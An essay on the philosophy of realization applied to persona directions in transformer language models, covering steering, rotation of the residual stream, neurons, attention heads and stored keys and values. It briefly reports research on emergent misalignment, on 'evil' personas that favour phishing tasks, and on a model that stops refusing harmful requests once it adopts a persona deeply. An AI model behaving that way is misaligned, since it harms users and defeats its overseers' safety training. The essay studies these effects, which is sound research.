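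### Constitutive relevance and realization

A realizer has to be sufficient for what it realizes, but a component only has to contribute. Wilson and Craver discuss the action potential, an electrical wave that travels along a neuron. Several kinds of ion channel in the neuron's membrane together realize it. The sodium channel is responsible for the initial rise in voltage, so it is constitutively relevant to the action potential but does not realize it by itself.

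Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* (2011) treats components as INUS conditions, the necessary parts of a collection that is sufficient for the phenomenon. Craver and colleagues see some promise in this analysis. Endicott allows that a realizer might be only an INUS condition, so how much the two claims differ depends partly on how much one treats as background.

Realization also runs in one direction, since the activations realize the character, not the reverse. Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, objects that mutual manipulability, taken as a theory of what constitution is, makes the relation between levels symmetrical, while explanations are supposed to be asymmetrical. Craver and colleagues can answer that the experiments are only evidence of constitution, and that researchers can test a one-way relation by intervening at either level.

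Although constitutive relevance is the weaker claim, it doesn't simply follow from realization. On the flat account, and on Shoemaker's version of the subset account, the realizer is a property of the whole network, not one of its components. The dimensioned account is closer to Craver's, because it has many components jointly realizing the character, each making its own contribution.

Craver and colleagues have so far worked out their view only for particular events, such as one worm's reversal on one occasion. So even if a projection were constitutively relevant to one comforting reply, extending the claim to kindness in general would take further argument. Each disposition also needs its own test, since in the toy network only x is constitutively relevant to the comforting, but both x and y are to the refusals.

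## Whether residual-stream directions are parts of a network

Steering and prompting experiments can show that the toy network's comforting depends on x. But on Craver's original account, only a part of the network can be constitutively relevant to what the network does, and Gillett's definition also explains a whole by the properties of its parts. Directions in activation space are much less obviously parts of a network than atoms are parts of a diamond or nerve cells are parts of a worm.

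### Many exact ways to divide a vector

For this question, let the toy network's two units be the two coordinates of a very small residual stream. Its activation vector is then a sum of two components, one along each unit's axis:

(0.72, 0.96) = 0.72 × (1, 0) + 0.96 × (0, 1)

It is also a single component along v:

(0.72, 0.96) = 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8)

Along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles to each other, the components are 1.152 and 0.336. In general, for any direction u of length one and a direction u′ of length one at right angles to it,

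h = (h · u)u + (h · u′)u′

There is one such equation for every angle, and all of them are exact. If the directions don't have to be at right angles, the vector can be split in even more ways, including some with more components than it has coordinates. For example, the same vector is 0.5 along v plus 0.42 along the first unit's axis plus 0.56 along the second's.

So we can't tell from arithmetic alone whether this vector is made up of one, two or three things. Millière and Buckner warn against mistaking a redescription of a language model for an explanation of it. Someone could write out the whole model as one mathematical function and still not know what causes its behaviour. Writing the vector as an exact sum also only redescribes it. The terms of the sum are parts only if something about how the network works favours that way of dividing the vector.

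### Rotating the residual stream

Editing a transformer's weights can rotate its residual stream without changing its outputs. This weakens the case for singling out the units' own axes as parts of the network, though they seem to be the best candidates because the computer stores one number for each.

In the toy network, a rotation that carries v onto the first axis changes the activations from (0.72, 0.96) to (1.2, 0), and the rules have to change to match. The comforting, which depended on 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, now depends on the first alone. The refusals, which depended on −0.2 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, now depend on the sum of the two. The original and rotated networks behave identically, but in the original, neither unit's activation is enough for the comforting by itself. In the rotated network, the first unit's activation is enough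 for both dispositions and the second unit contributes nothing.

In a transformer, let Q be the rotation and Qᵀ the matrix that undoes it. W_in stands for any weights that read from the stream, and W_out for any that write to it. The changes are

h → Qh, W_in → W_in Qᵀ, W_out → Q W_out

and what each layer receives is the same as before:

(W_in Qᵀ)(Qh) = W_in h

The queries, keys and values therefore stay exactly the same, and only the stream changes. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the outputs match for every input. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the match to about 14 decimal places, and shows that rotating the stream without adjusting the weights changes what the model computes.

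For this to work, the same rotation has to apply to the initial token vectors, every layer and the output stage, because they all use one stream (*ARO*, 2026). The theorem described in *QuaRot* (2024) also assumes that each block normalizes its input first, and the type of normalization matters. RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't affect. For example, rotating (0.72, 0.96) to (1.2, 0) leaves its length at 1.2. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which would single out the axes, but engineers can move the scales into neighbouring weights before rotating.

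LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. That leaves (−0.12, 0.12) from the original vector and (0.6, −0.6) from the rotated one, which differ in length. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, LayerNorm treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. This too can be fixed, by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, which converts the network into an equivalent one that uses RMSNorm.

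Normalization preserves some of the stream's geometry. Without it, the weights could compensate for any reversible linear change to the stream, even one that turned right angles into other angles. Normalization rules such changes out because they stretch some vectors more than others. But it doesn't fix the number of coordinates. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that Q can have more rows than columns, which gives the network extra coordinates without altering what it does. The toy network could therefore have had three units and behaved the same way.

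Training introduces a different sort of exception. Caples observes that a trained model's stream coordinates vary widely in scale, although theories of the transformer give no reason to expect any coordinate to matter more than another. Anthropic researchers had earlier ruled out several causes and mainly suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. So training may treat some axes differently from others. The finished model's behaviour does not depend on these differences, since *QuaRot* removes unusually large coordinates by rotation.

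All this counts against treating the coordinate axes as special, but not against v. A rotation carries the persona direction along with everything else, and the projection stays the same:

(Qh) · (Qv) = h · v

In both versions of the toy network, x is 1.2, so any special status v has comes from how the network produces and uses x.

### Neurons behind a nonlinearity

The hidden units of a transformer's perceptrons, which this literature calls neurons, cannot be rotated in this way because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and applies the nonlinearity, a function whose graph is not a straight line, to the result.

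One of the simplest nonlinearities replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns two neurons' sums of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by a quarter turn first makes the sums 1 and 1, which the nonlinearity leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. Mixing the neurons can therefore change the result, although renumbering them does not. This means neurons have a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the network's workings single out.

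The stream can also be divided by neuron, and this division stays the same when the axes are rotated. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, which is why *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". For example, the toy network's vector could be the sum of (1, 0.5) from neuron A and (−0.28, 0.46) from neuron B.

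| | Adds to stream | Adds after rotation | Contribution to x | Contribution to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Neuron B | (−0.28, 0.46) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | (0.72, 0.96) | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |

When B is silenced, the network comforts people but also mocks them. Silencing A produces a network that neither comforts people nor declines to mock them. The rotation does not change these results.

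The philosophers of realization and mechanisms did not consider whether directions are parts. Their accounts leave room for at least four answers.

### Directions as parts

A direction can be part of a network even if the network can be divided in many other ways, just as a slice is part of a loaf that could have been cut differently. Williams and colleagues go further and question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them are the real parts. Williams and colleagues think that researchers should likewise judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They discuss sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many simpler features, often treated as directions. The number of features found depends on the experimenter's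 choices. This variation, which researchers often regard as a defect, is one only if there is a single correct decomposition. By Williams and colleagues' pragmatic standard, a persona direction that helps people predict and control a character has a good claim to be a part of the network.

But overlapping directions don't behave like slices. The toy network's rules use x and x + y, which correspond to v and a direction 45° away from it. Moving the activations by 1 along v raises both x and x + y by 1, so the two directions can't be changed as if they were separate pieces. A pluralist could also accept that v is useful in explanations without accepting that it is a part, much as a bank's average balance is useful without being an account.

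Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives another reason for caution. He found a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and pairs of vectors where each vector steers towards its own task but their sum steers towards a third, unrelated one. If a direction were a part with one job, adding more of it should not change that job. Hewitt obtained these vectors by optimizing them for their effects, whereas persona directions usually come from averaging, so the results don't show that persona directions behave this way. Hewitt doubts that averages are any more natural, though he allows that some directions may be truly linear.

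If directions are parts, x can be one of the properties that realize the character on the dimensioned account. But the account also requires the other properties, and choosing v still leaves countless ways to divide up the rest of a stream with thousands of dimensions. The mutual manipulability account fares better, because steering and ablation would intervene on a part directly. Craver and colleagues' matching requirement would also offer some protection against effects like Hewitt's, since it restricts steering to projections that prompts also produce.

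### Subspaces as parts in an extended sense

A subspace contains every linear combination of a chosen set of directions, so two non-parallel directions give a plane. Telephone companies used to send many calls down one cable by giving each call its own band of frequencies. The calls shared the same copper, but engineers could boost or block a single band, so one could reasonably count the bands as parts of the system. A subspace could be a part of the residual stream in the same extended sense if some components write to it, others read from it, and it can vary while the rest of the stream stays the same.

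This avoids choosing axes within the subspace and fits Lu and colleagues' finding that roles vary along several dimensions. In the toy network, however, the character depends on both x and y, so the relevant subspace is the entire stream, and calling the entire stream a part does not explain how it divides.

A more serious difficulty is that subspaces, unlike frequency bands, may have to overlap. A stream with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to each other. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be independent. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this sort of compression in the residual stream, where the need for it is much greater, but not among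 neurons. If so, separate channels are least likely in the residual stream, which is where researchers look for persona directions.

Researchers cannot identify a channel just by checking which components have weights that connect through it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that when many features share a narrow residual stream, there can be large weights between components that never interact on real text. A defender of channels would therefore have to show that the components use the subspace when the model is writing in character.

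On the dimensioned account, the state of such a channel could be one property of one part. Its contribution would be modest, because a channel only carries what other parts write to it, but it would still count. On the mutual manipulability account, the experiments would have to target the whole subspace, because removing only the direction v from a 10-dimensional channel would damage the part without removing it, and the character might survive.

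### A projection as a property of a layer's state

The most natural reading of the mathematics is probably that x is a number calculated from the whole activation vector, and v specifies the calculation. On this reading, x is like the average age of a committee, which can affect the committee's decisions but isn't one of its members. The projection has the same value after a rotation, and the reading doesn't require deciding which other directions to count. Projections can also overlap, just as a committee can have both an average age and an oldest member.

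Even on this answer, x can fit into the dimensioned account, because that account's realizers are *properties* of parts. The residual stream at layer 20, while the model processes a given token, is one stage of the computation, and calling it a part of the running network is fairly uncontroversial. Having x at 1.2 can then be a property of that part and can help realize the character alongside properties of other parts.

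The mutual manipulability account can also treat the layer's stream as the component, and a certain projection of that stream as the component's contribution. However, most of what a model does with a token passes through every layer's stream, so finding that layer 20 is relevant to comforting would be about as informative as finding that the brain is relevant to speech. The informative claim is that x, out of all the stream's properties, makes the difference. Craver and colleagues' revised account can state this without calling x a part, since its only test is whether something lies causally between an input and an output.

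The weakness of this answer is that it allows too many properties. The square of x is a property of the stream, and so is x + y whenever y is negative. The important properties are the ones that later layers respond to. The toy network's rules show that these are x and x + y. In a real model, if later layers can respond to one direction as irregularly as they did in Hewitt's experiments, a projection may only roughly approximate the important property.

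### Units as parts and directions as relations among them

Having x at 1.2 is also a fact about a combination of two activations. One could therefore say that the units are the parts and that v specifies the weight of each. If the units are coordinates of the stream, rotation seems to make this choice of parts arbitrary. A defender can fairly reply that the rotated network is a different network with the same character but different realizers, though Shapiro would presumably call this a trivial case of multiple realization. The reply also doesn't show that any coordinate is a *working* part, because the layers combine all the coordinates before doing anything with them.

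Neurons are better candidates for parts, and attention heads could also be candidates. The usual objection has been that individual neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, so listing them would explain nothing. Several researchers challenged this objection in late 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable. He examined neurons in the image model InceptionV1 and in the perceptrons of language models. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but says the exact figures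 depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" and then grew to detect "diy" and "do it yourself" might seem to have unrelated jobs to someone who hadn't watched it develop.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, studied perceptron neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its perceptrons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse, as measured by its training loss. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then applied the same limit on how much worse predictions could get to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about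 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts are for predicting text in general, and a single disposition may need far fewer neurons, but they suggest that a complete list of a character's realizers could be very long even if each entry is easy to understand.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes perceptron neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. It uses the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way of seeing which concepts are present partway through a model's computation. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt concerns the unrelated question of who wrote the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in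 about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

These findings don't carry over directly to residual-stream directions, because nothing fixes the stream's axes the way a nonlinearity fixes the neurons' axes. They do bear on some directions, since the vector that a neuron adds to the stream is a direction in it. Such a direction keeps roughly the same meaning across layers, which also supports the idea that the stream is a shared channel. Rotating the stream's axes doesn't undermine this, because the same rotation has to apply at every layer. But a persona direction comes from averaging over many responses and could mix the output vectors of thousands of neurons. Researchers could check by multiplying each neuron's activation by the dot product of its output vector with the persona direction v, which gives the neuron's contribution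 to the projection onto v.

If a few neurons supplied most of the projection, the dimensioned account could give a simple explanation of it in terms of what those neurons do. The mutual manipulability account would then require different experiments, because steering and ablation at layer 20 change the stream after the earlier neurons have written to it and so don't intervene on those neurons. In the toy network, ablating v has the same effect as silencing A and B together. A researcher would have to silence them one at a time to discover that the comforting depends on A but not on B, while the refusals depend on both.

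## Core and total realizers of a character in a transformer

Having x at 1.2 gives the toy network its character only given the rules and the value of y. Pain raises the same difficulty, since the firing of C-fibres hurts someone only given much else in the nervous system. In 1981 Shoemaker responded by distinguishing core realizers from total realizers. Robert Wilson's *Two Views of Realization* (2001) defines both. (He is Craver's co-author on *Realization*, not Jessica Wilson, who defends the subset account.) Suppose that a system S realizes a property H.

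- A core realizer of H is a state of the part of S that people most readily identify as playing a crucial causal role in producing or sustaining H.
- A total realizer of H is a state of S that includes a core realizer and is sufficient for H.

The non-core part of a total realizer is everything it includes besides the core realizer. Background conditions are things that S needs in order to exist and function but that are not states of S.

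Wilson's example is having a blood pressure of 120/80. The core realizer might be having a strong heart and clogged arteries. With different blood or capillaries, the same heart and arteries might produce a different pressure, so the total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system. Oxygen in the air is a background condition. Having brown hair is neither a realizer nor a background condition, because it isn't a state of the circulatory system and the system doesn't depend on it. Wilson adds that even a total realizer guarantees the blood pressure only when the background conditions hold.

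Which part counts as the core depends partly on what people already know and what they are asking. The rise in x from 0.2 to 1.2 explains why the toy network comforts people after a caring prompt but not before. The network's threshold of 1 explains why it comforts people when another network with the same x but a threshold of 2 does not. For the refusals, the prompt raises x + y by 1.6, with 1 from x and 0.6 from y, so calling x their core realizer is a judgement about which contribution stands out.

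Wilson doesn't think a system's boundaries depend on our questions. Biologists discovered what makes up the digestive system, and they can't change its boundaries by asking a different question. If he is right, the claim that a projection is a character's core realizer depends partly on the questions of the people making it, but a claim about the total realizer does not.

### Realizers larger than the individual

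Many philosophers have assumed that a realizer is sufficient for what it realizes and consists entirely of physical states inside the individual. Wilson argues that often no single state meets both conditions. An organism's fitness is its propensity to survive and reproduce, which biologists might express as a 0.7 probability of surviving and an expected 2.2 offspring. Two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness if they live in different places. The state sufficient for an organism's fitness therefore includes both the organism and its niche. Wilson calls this a wide realization. The fitness still belongs to the organism, even though its realizer extends beyond the organism.

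In some cases even the core realizer lies partly outside the individual. When someone withdraws money from a bank by signing a piece of paper, the core realizer is the signing, which involves a pen and paper as well as the person. The rest of the total realizer includes the banking system.

Wilson argues that keeping realizers inside individuals by treating everything outside as background makes realization too easy. With the right background, the firing of a single neuron could totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green. The same objection applies to a projection x if the later weights are only background, because a value of 1.2 could then realize kindness in one network and cruelty in another. This is a good reason to include the weights in the total realizer, although some defenders of the flat account would leave them out.

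The weak point is the notion of a system, which Wilson admits in *Realization: Metaphysics, Mind, and Science* (2004) is central to his view and unexplained. A predator and its prey don't form a unit as clearly as a stomach and intestines do. Wilson also discusses a stricter test by the philosopher Jack Lyons, under which something realizes a system for a cognitive task only if it performs the task without relying on other cognitive functions, performs no other cognitive functions itself, and has no smaller part that could perform the task. Wilson points out that a general version of this test might exclude the circulatory system, which also helps with immunity and hydration. Whatever realizes an assistant's kindness would probably fail too, because a transformer uses many of the same components for almost everything.

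The obvious system for a character is one running conversation, including the weights, stored keys and values, and current activations. A narrower system would leave out the model's knowledge of chemistry, just as the circulatory system leaves out hair. This would help the subset account, which otherwise implies that the network's complete state is a realizer of kindness. But nobody yet knows where the narrower system's boundary would be.

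### Sorting the contents of a forward pass

The classification below applies Wilson's scheme, which long predates transformers, and neither he nor anyone else has established this classification as a result. The system here is one running conversation.

| Item | Most plausible class | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Projection at middle layers during a reply | Core realizer | A step in exercising the character |
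| Attention heads that write the projection | Non-core part | Core realizer |
| Weights that read the projection | Non-core part | Core realizer, when comparing models |
| Stored keys and values | Non-core part during a reply | Core realizer of the lasting character |
| Text of the system prompt | Cause of the character | Part of a wide realizer |
| Chip states that encode the numbers | The same realizer, described physically | Background condition |
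| Electricity and cooling | Background conditions | None |

### The projection and the weights that read it

Beckmann and Butlin make the best case for treating the projection as the core. They argue that persona directions are "gateway features", single directions that open up a wide range of pathways already present in the weights. Part of their evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training a model to delete files can't plausibly have built new pathways for medical advice, political opinions and dinner invitations, so those pathways must have existed already. The training made them accessible by moving the activations along a persona direction.

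If the projection selects a pathway, it has to do so before the model has gone far down another. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones, which suggests that the projection in the central layers is the better candidate for the core. A late projection could still help someone predict the reply, but it may be more like the toy network's display.

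On the gateway picture, the weights could still be like the records in the jukebox, unless kind and unkind characters use the same pathways. Beckmann and Butlin describe two findings that suggest these characters share at least some pathways. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, its activation is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but under an "evil" persona its activation is high for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues similarly found that a direction tracking whether a claim is true follows what the current persona treats as true. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas may largely share circuits, with a few directions adjusting how the model uses them.

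This supports calling the projection the core realizer when comparing two conversations with the same model, since the weights are the same in both. When comparing two models with similar projections, it may be more informative to call the weights that act on those projections the core.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider their *model-persona view*, which gives the weights more prominence. On this view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour when a particular persona is active. The same helpful-assistant mind could then be present on every server that runs the model. They consider this one of three serious candidates and don't choose between them. They are asking what the minds are, if there are any, but one could also propose that these mechanisms realize the character.

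The mechanisms alone aren't enough to give a model a character. A model that has always behaved well may still contain the pathways for an "evil" persona, but it would be odd to say that it therefore has an evil character. It has only the potential to acquire one. Something about the current conversation turns that potential into a character, so the total realizer has to include that as well as the mechanisms.

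The projection's contribution also depends on the rest of the state. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait directions from models prompted to adopt different personas. The direction for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the persona, and these changes corresponded to differences in how steering affected behaviour. A direction found in the default assistant may therefore be a poor guide to the core realizer of assertiveness when the model plays a pirate.

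A model can also play a role without taking on the character. Beckmann and Butlin report that an assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that has adopted the persona more deeply does not. They think of roles as shallow patterns of behaviour on top of a persona. On this view, a projection that changed only the way a model talks would belong to the core realizer of a role rather than a character, even if most readers would recognize the character's voice.

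### The heads that write the projection

Attention heads are a rival candidate for the core. *Steering at the Source* measured separate persona directions in the outputs of individual attention layers and perceptrons in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the residual stream, a trait's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen for most traits, layer 14 in Llama), and then stayed nearly constant. Steering that attention layer's output strongly increased the trait, while steering the perceptrons' outputs had little effect.

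To find which heads were responsible, the researchers took the dot product of each head's contribution with the persona direction for the whole attention layer's output. In each model, three heads scored far higher than the rest, and these were largely the same for all six traits tested, which included evil, humorous and passionate. Steering only these heads produced the traits and harmed the text's coherence less than steering the residual stream did.

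Wilson's definition appeals to what people most readily identify as crucial, so either these heads or the projection they help to write can count as the core. Someone who wants to change a trait without garbling the text has a good reason to choose the heads, while someone studying what the later layers respond to will choose the projection.

The heads are less plausibly what makes a particular conversation kind. A head's output is a weighted sum of stored values, passed through a fixed matrix, so the same three heads could bring kindness into one conversation and cruelty into another, depending on the values stored at earlier tokens.

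### Stored keys and values

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B to find out what happens to a persona between replies. Both used a conversation from the Assistant Axis study that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. They call the resulting persona "Aura", a name they take from Chalmers.

In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin compared an ordinary run with one in which they capped the activations only while the model was writing, to keep it near the assistant end of the axis. The capped model stayed near that end during its own replies, while the uncapped model drifted away. But their projections were almost identical while they were reading the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages, and that the assistant's persona is active only while the assistant is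 writing.

So something else has to carry the persona from one reply to the next. In the second experiment, they let the model process an Aura conversation, then shifted its stored keys and values at layers 32 to 47 by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. They did this only at the tokens the assistant had written, without changing the text. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited model always called itself a "language model". They also asked 12 other questions about topics like experience and safety, ten times each, and had a language model score the answers from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

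Because the text was the same in both conditions, the model can't have been reconstructing its persona from the words alone. The score didn't fall to zero, which could mean that the words also contribute or that the edit was too small. Beckmann and Butlin call the results preliminary. The experiment covered one model and one unusual persona, and claiming to be conscious is a narrower trait than kindness. Still, it is close to the experiment needed to test whether stored keys and values belong to the realizer.

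In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) replaced stored keys and values instead of shifting them. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B to be Reyes, a terse emergency-room nurse, and asked it about a dead sourdough starter. As it replied, they overwrote its keys and values with those from another run, in which the model was Priya, an anxious graduate of a coding bootcamp. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no", and measured vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total.

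| Layers replaced | Priya phrases per 100 words | Variety of vocabulary | Shift towards Priya at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | Text stayed fluent | −1.38 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 |

The last column compares the activations' distances from the two personas in a ten-dimensional persona space, where positive numbers mean the activations were closer to Priya. The last three rows are nearly equal on this measure, but the texts were very different. Replacing the late layers produced repetitive text, and replacing every layer produced phrases like "three months, three months, three months". Only replacing the middle layers produced a fairly natural Priya. A position in persona space at layer 28 therefore can't be a total realizer, since the model could be in nearly the same position and behave quite differently.

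The replacement keys and values also carried traces of Priya's earlier words. To check whether these explained the result, Sun and colleagues ran the two prompts on the same sequence of tokens and transferred the keys and values between them. Replacing layers 9–20 still shifted the activations towards Priya, by 3.60 compared with 3.83 before. This supports the view that stored keys and values have a separate role, but the evidence comes from one pair of personas and one question. Many of Priya's phrases are also hesitations, which are a crude measure of a persona.

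*Memory Inception* (2026) steers models by manipulating their stored keys and values. In tests of the Big Five personality traits on Llama and Qwen3, this worked better than a standard method of adding directions to activations. Whether it worked better than prompting depended on the model and the task.

Stored keys and values are at least a non-core part of the total realizer rather than background conditions, because the network produces and uses them, they differ between conversations, and changing them can change the character. For a character that lasts from one reply to the next, they may be the core, because neither the fixed weights nor the temporary projection can explain why the assistant in a particular conversation is still kind.

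### The system prompt and the hardware

A system prompt with an instruction to be caring seems to be a cause of the character, like the factory that makes a mousetrap. The model processes the prompt once, and the prompt then affects later computation through the keys and values stored at its tokens. This might suggest that the text itself has no further role.

However, that influence is often large. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B tasks along with descriptions of characters, such as an engineer or a counsellor. The model's replies used words typical of the character in 16 of 24 cases. Xu then estimated the description's contribution to the activation vector at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at layer 14. The typical words still appeared in 15 cases, compared with only one when Xu deleted the description from the prompt.

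Xu also tried the reverse, copying the whole activation vector from a prompt with a description into one without it, again at the last token and layer 14. On a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, the gap between the model's predictions and those it made with the description fell only from 3.05 to 2.64. Inserting an estimated vector at nine layers barely helped. Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the description as it writes. Even the complete activation vector at one layer and one token can therefore be far from sufficient for a character. Steering could still work, because it usually changes every token of a reply, whereas these experiments changed only one token position.

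The stored keys and values at the description's tokens can account for Xu's results, so the text may still be only a cause. But Beckmann and Butlin explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the usual practice is to discard the old keys and values and recompute them from the transcript on the new server. Between messages, an assistant's character might then depend on a transcript in a database and on software that will feed it to the right model.

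On Wilson's view, if the assistant still has its character during the gap, that character has a wide realizer that includes the transcript, just as an organism's fitness has one that includes its niche. The transcript itself would not be kind. Alternatively, the conversation's virtual instance might cease to exist when its keys and values do, and a new one with the same character might begin on the next server. Beckmann and Butlin allow for both readings. They think it is plausible that one instance continues with interruptions, because the new server reproduces almost exactly the same numbers.

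No particular chip is a good candidate for the bearer of a character, because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. But the chips' electrical states encode the activations, keys and weights that make up the total realizer, so they aren't background conditions like the power supply and cooling. It seems better to regard them as the same realizer described at a lower level. Wilson notes that physiologists can tell us more about core and total realizers but aren't expected to tell us much about background conditions. Interpretability researchers likewise study projections and heads, not the power supply.

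### One pass or many

A comforting reply may take hundreds of forward passes, one for each token, but this alone doesn't rule out a single pass containing the character's realizer. A mousetrap has the ability to catch mice the whole time it is set, even though catching one takes time. Similarly, an assistant can be kind now even if showing it will take another 200 tokens.

It is hard to decide what a pass contains. If it contains only the activations computed for the current token, Beckmann and Butlin's first experiment is evidence against the realizer being there. While the model reads a user's message, the projection is a poor guide to the assistant's character, yet the character returns with the next reply. They suggest that the persona stays active in the sense that the model is poised to return to it. In the toy network, this would be like storing 1.2 and setting x to that value at the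 start of every reply. If x fell to 0.2 while the network was reading, the network would still be kind, because 1.2 would still be stored.

If the pass includes the weights and the stored keys and values it draws on, it could be sufficient for the character at that moment, given the background conditions. Most of the total realizer would then exist before the pass begins and remain after it ends. The current projection would be the core realizer only of what the assistant is doing at that token.

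Sun and colleagues found a further sign that a projection doesn't last. They added vectors at layer 24 or 28 to push the activations towards a target persona. In three of the four set-ups, the model's own change over the next pass was almost exactly as large as the added vector and pointed in nearly the opposite direction. This is less surprising given the architecture, because each pass starts afresh from a token. An addition at a late layer can affect later passes only through the token the model outputs and the keys and values of the few layers above. Adding the vector at a middle layer might have a more lasting effect, but they didn't test that.

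Exercising a character differs from having one, and it takes more than one forward pass. Wilson and Craver discuss a formula on which an object's having one property *over an interval* is realized by its having another over the same interval. They don't treat it as a strict requirement, but it suits activities well. An action potential, for example, can't occur at a single instant, because the voltage has to rise and then fall. Similarly, an episode of comforting would be realized by a sequence of states across many tokens, in the right order.

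*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measures such sequences by tracking how closely a model's activations align with several persona directions as the model reasons. It uses the changing pattern to predict whether the model will answer test questions correctly. Beckmann and Butlin also observe that the Aura readings fluctuate from token to token within a range. A reply's average or range is therefore a better guide to the character than a single reading.

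Treating the realizer as a process can cause trouble for functionalists. *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (Bartlett 2017) argues that experiences are processes, but that functional states, as philosophers usually conceive of them, can't be. A character avoids this problem because it is a set of standing dispositions, even though each exercise of it is a process. The problem would still arise for a functionalist who thought that comforting a user involved an experience of sympathy.

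None of this makes persona directions irrelevant to the lasting character. A value vector is a matrix W times the residual-stream vector h, if we leave out normalization, so adding αv to h changes the value by a fixed amount in a fixed direction:

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

A persona direction v has a counterpart Wv among the values stored by each attention head, and keys change in a similar way. In their second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin altered the persona by moving stored keys and values along the Assistant Axis. The best candidate for the core realizer of a lasting character may be how far the values stored at many past tokens extend along the Wv directions, rather than how far the current activation vector extends along v.

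## What adding a persona direction would have to show

Steering is the usual evidence that a persona direction matters to a character, but a successful experiment can support claims of very different strength:

- Steering causes the character. In at least some conversations, the model lacks the character without the added vector and has it with the vector.
- The steered state is enough in that network. While the weights and the rest of the conversation's state stay as they are, the character is present whenever the projection is that high.
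- The steered state guarantees the character by itself, whatever the rest of the network is like.

Suppose the toy network runs without its caring prompt, with x at 0.2 and y at −0.6. Adding less than 0.8 along v doesn't change how the network treats people. From 0.8 it comforts them, from 1.4 it also declines to mock them, and from 4.8 it produces only gibberish. So adding 1.4 causes the character, and is enough to produce it given the rules and the value of y. But adding 1.4 doesn't guarantee the character, because if y were −0.7, x + y would be 0.9 and the network would mock people.

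The same vector can have different effects in two networks that behave identically without it. In the rotated version of the toy network, the activations without a prompt are 0.2 and −0.6. Adding (0.6, 0.8) changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, so this network declines to mock people but doesn't comfort them. The same addition has the opposite result in the original network. A researcher can avoid this by rotating the vector too, but the right rotation depends on the particular network. A projection therefore can't guarantee a character by itself. Only a total realizer might, and steering changes only part of a total realizer.

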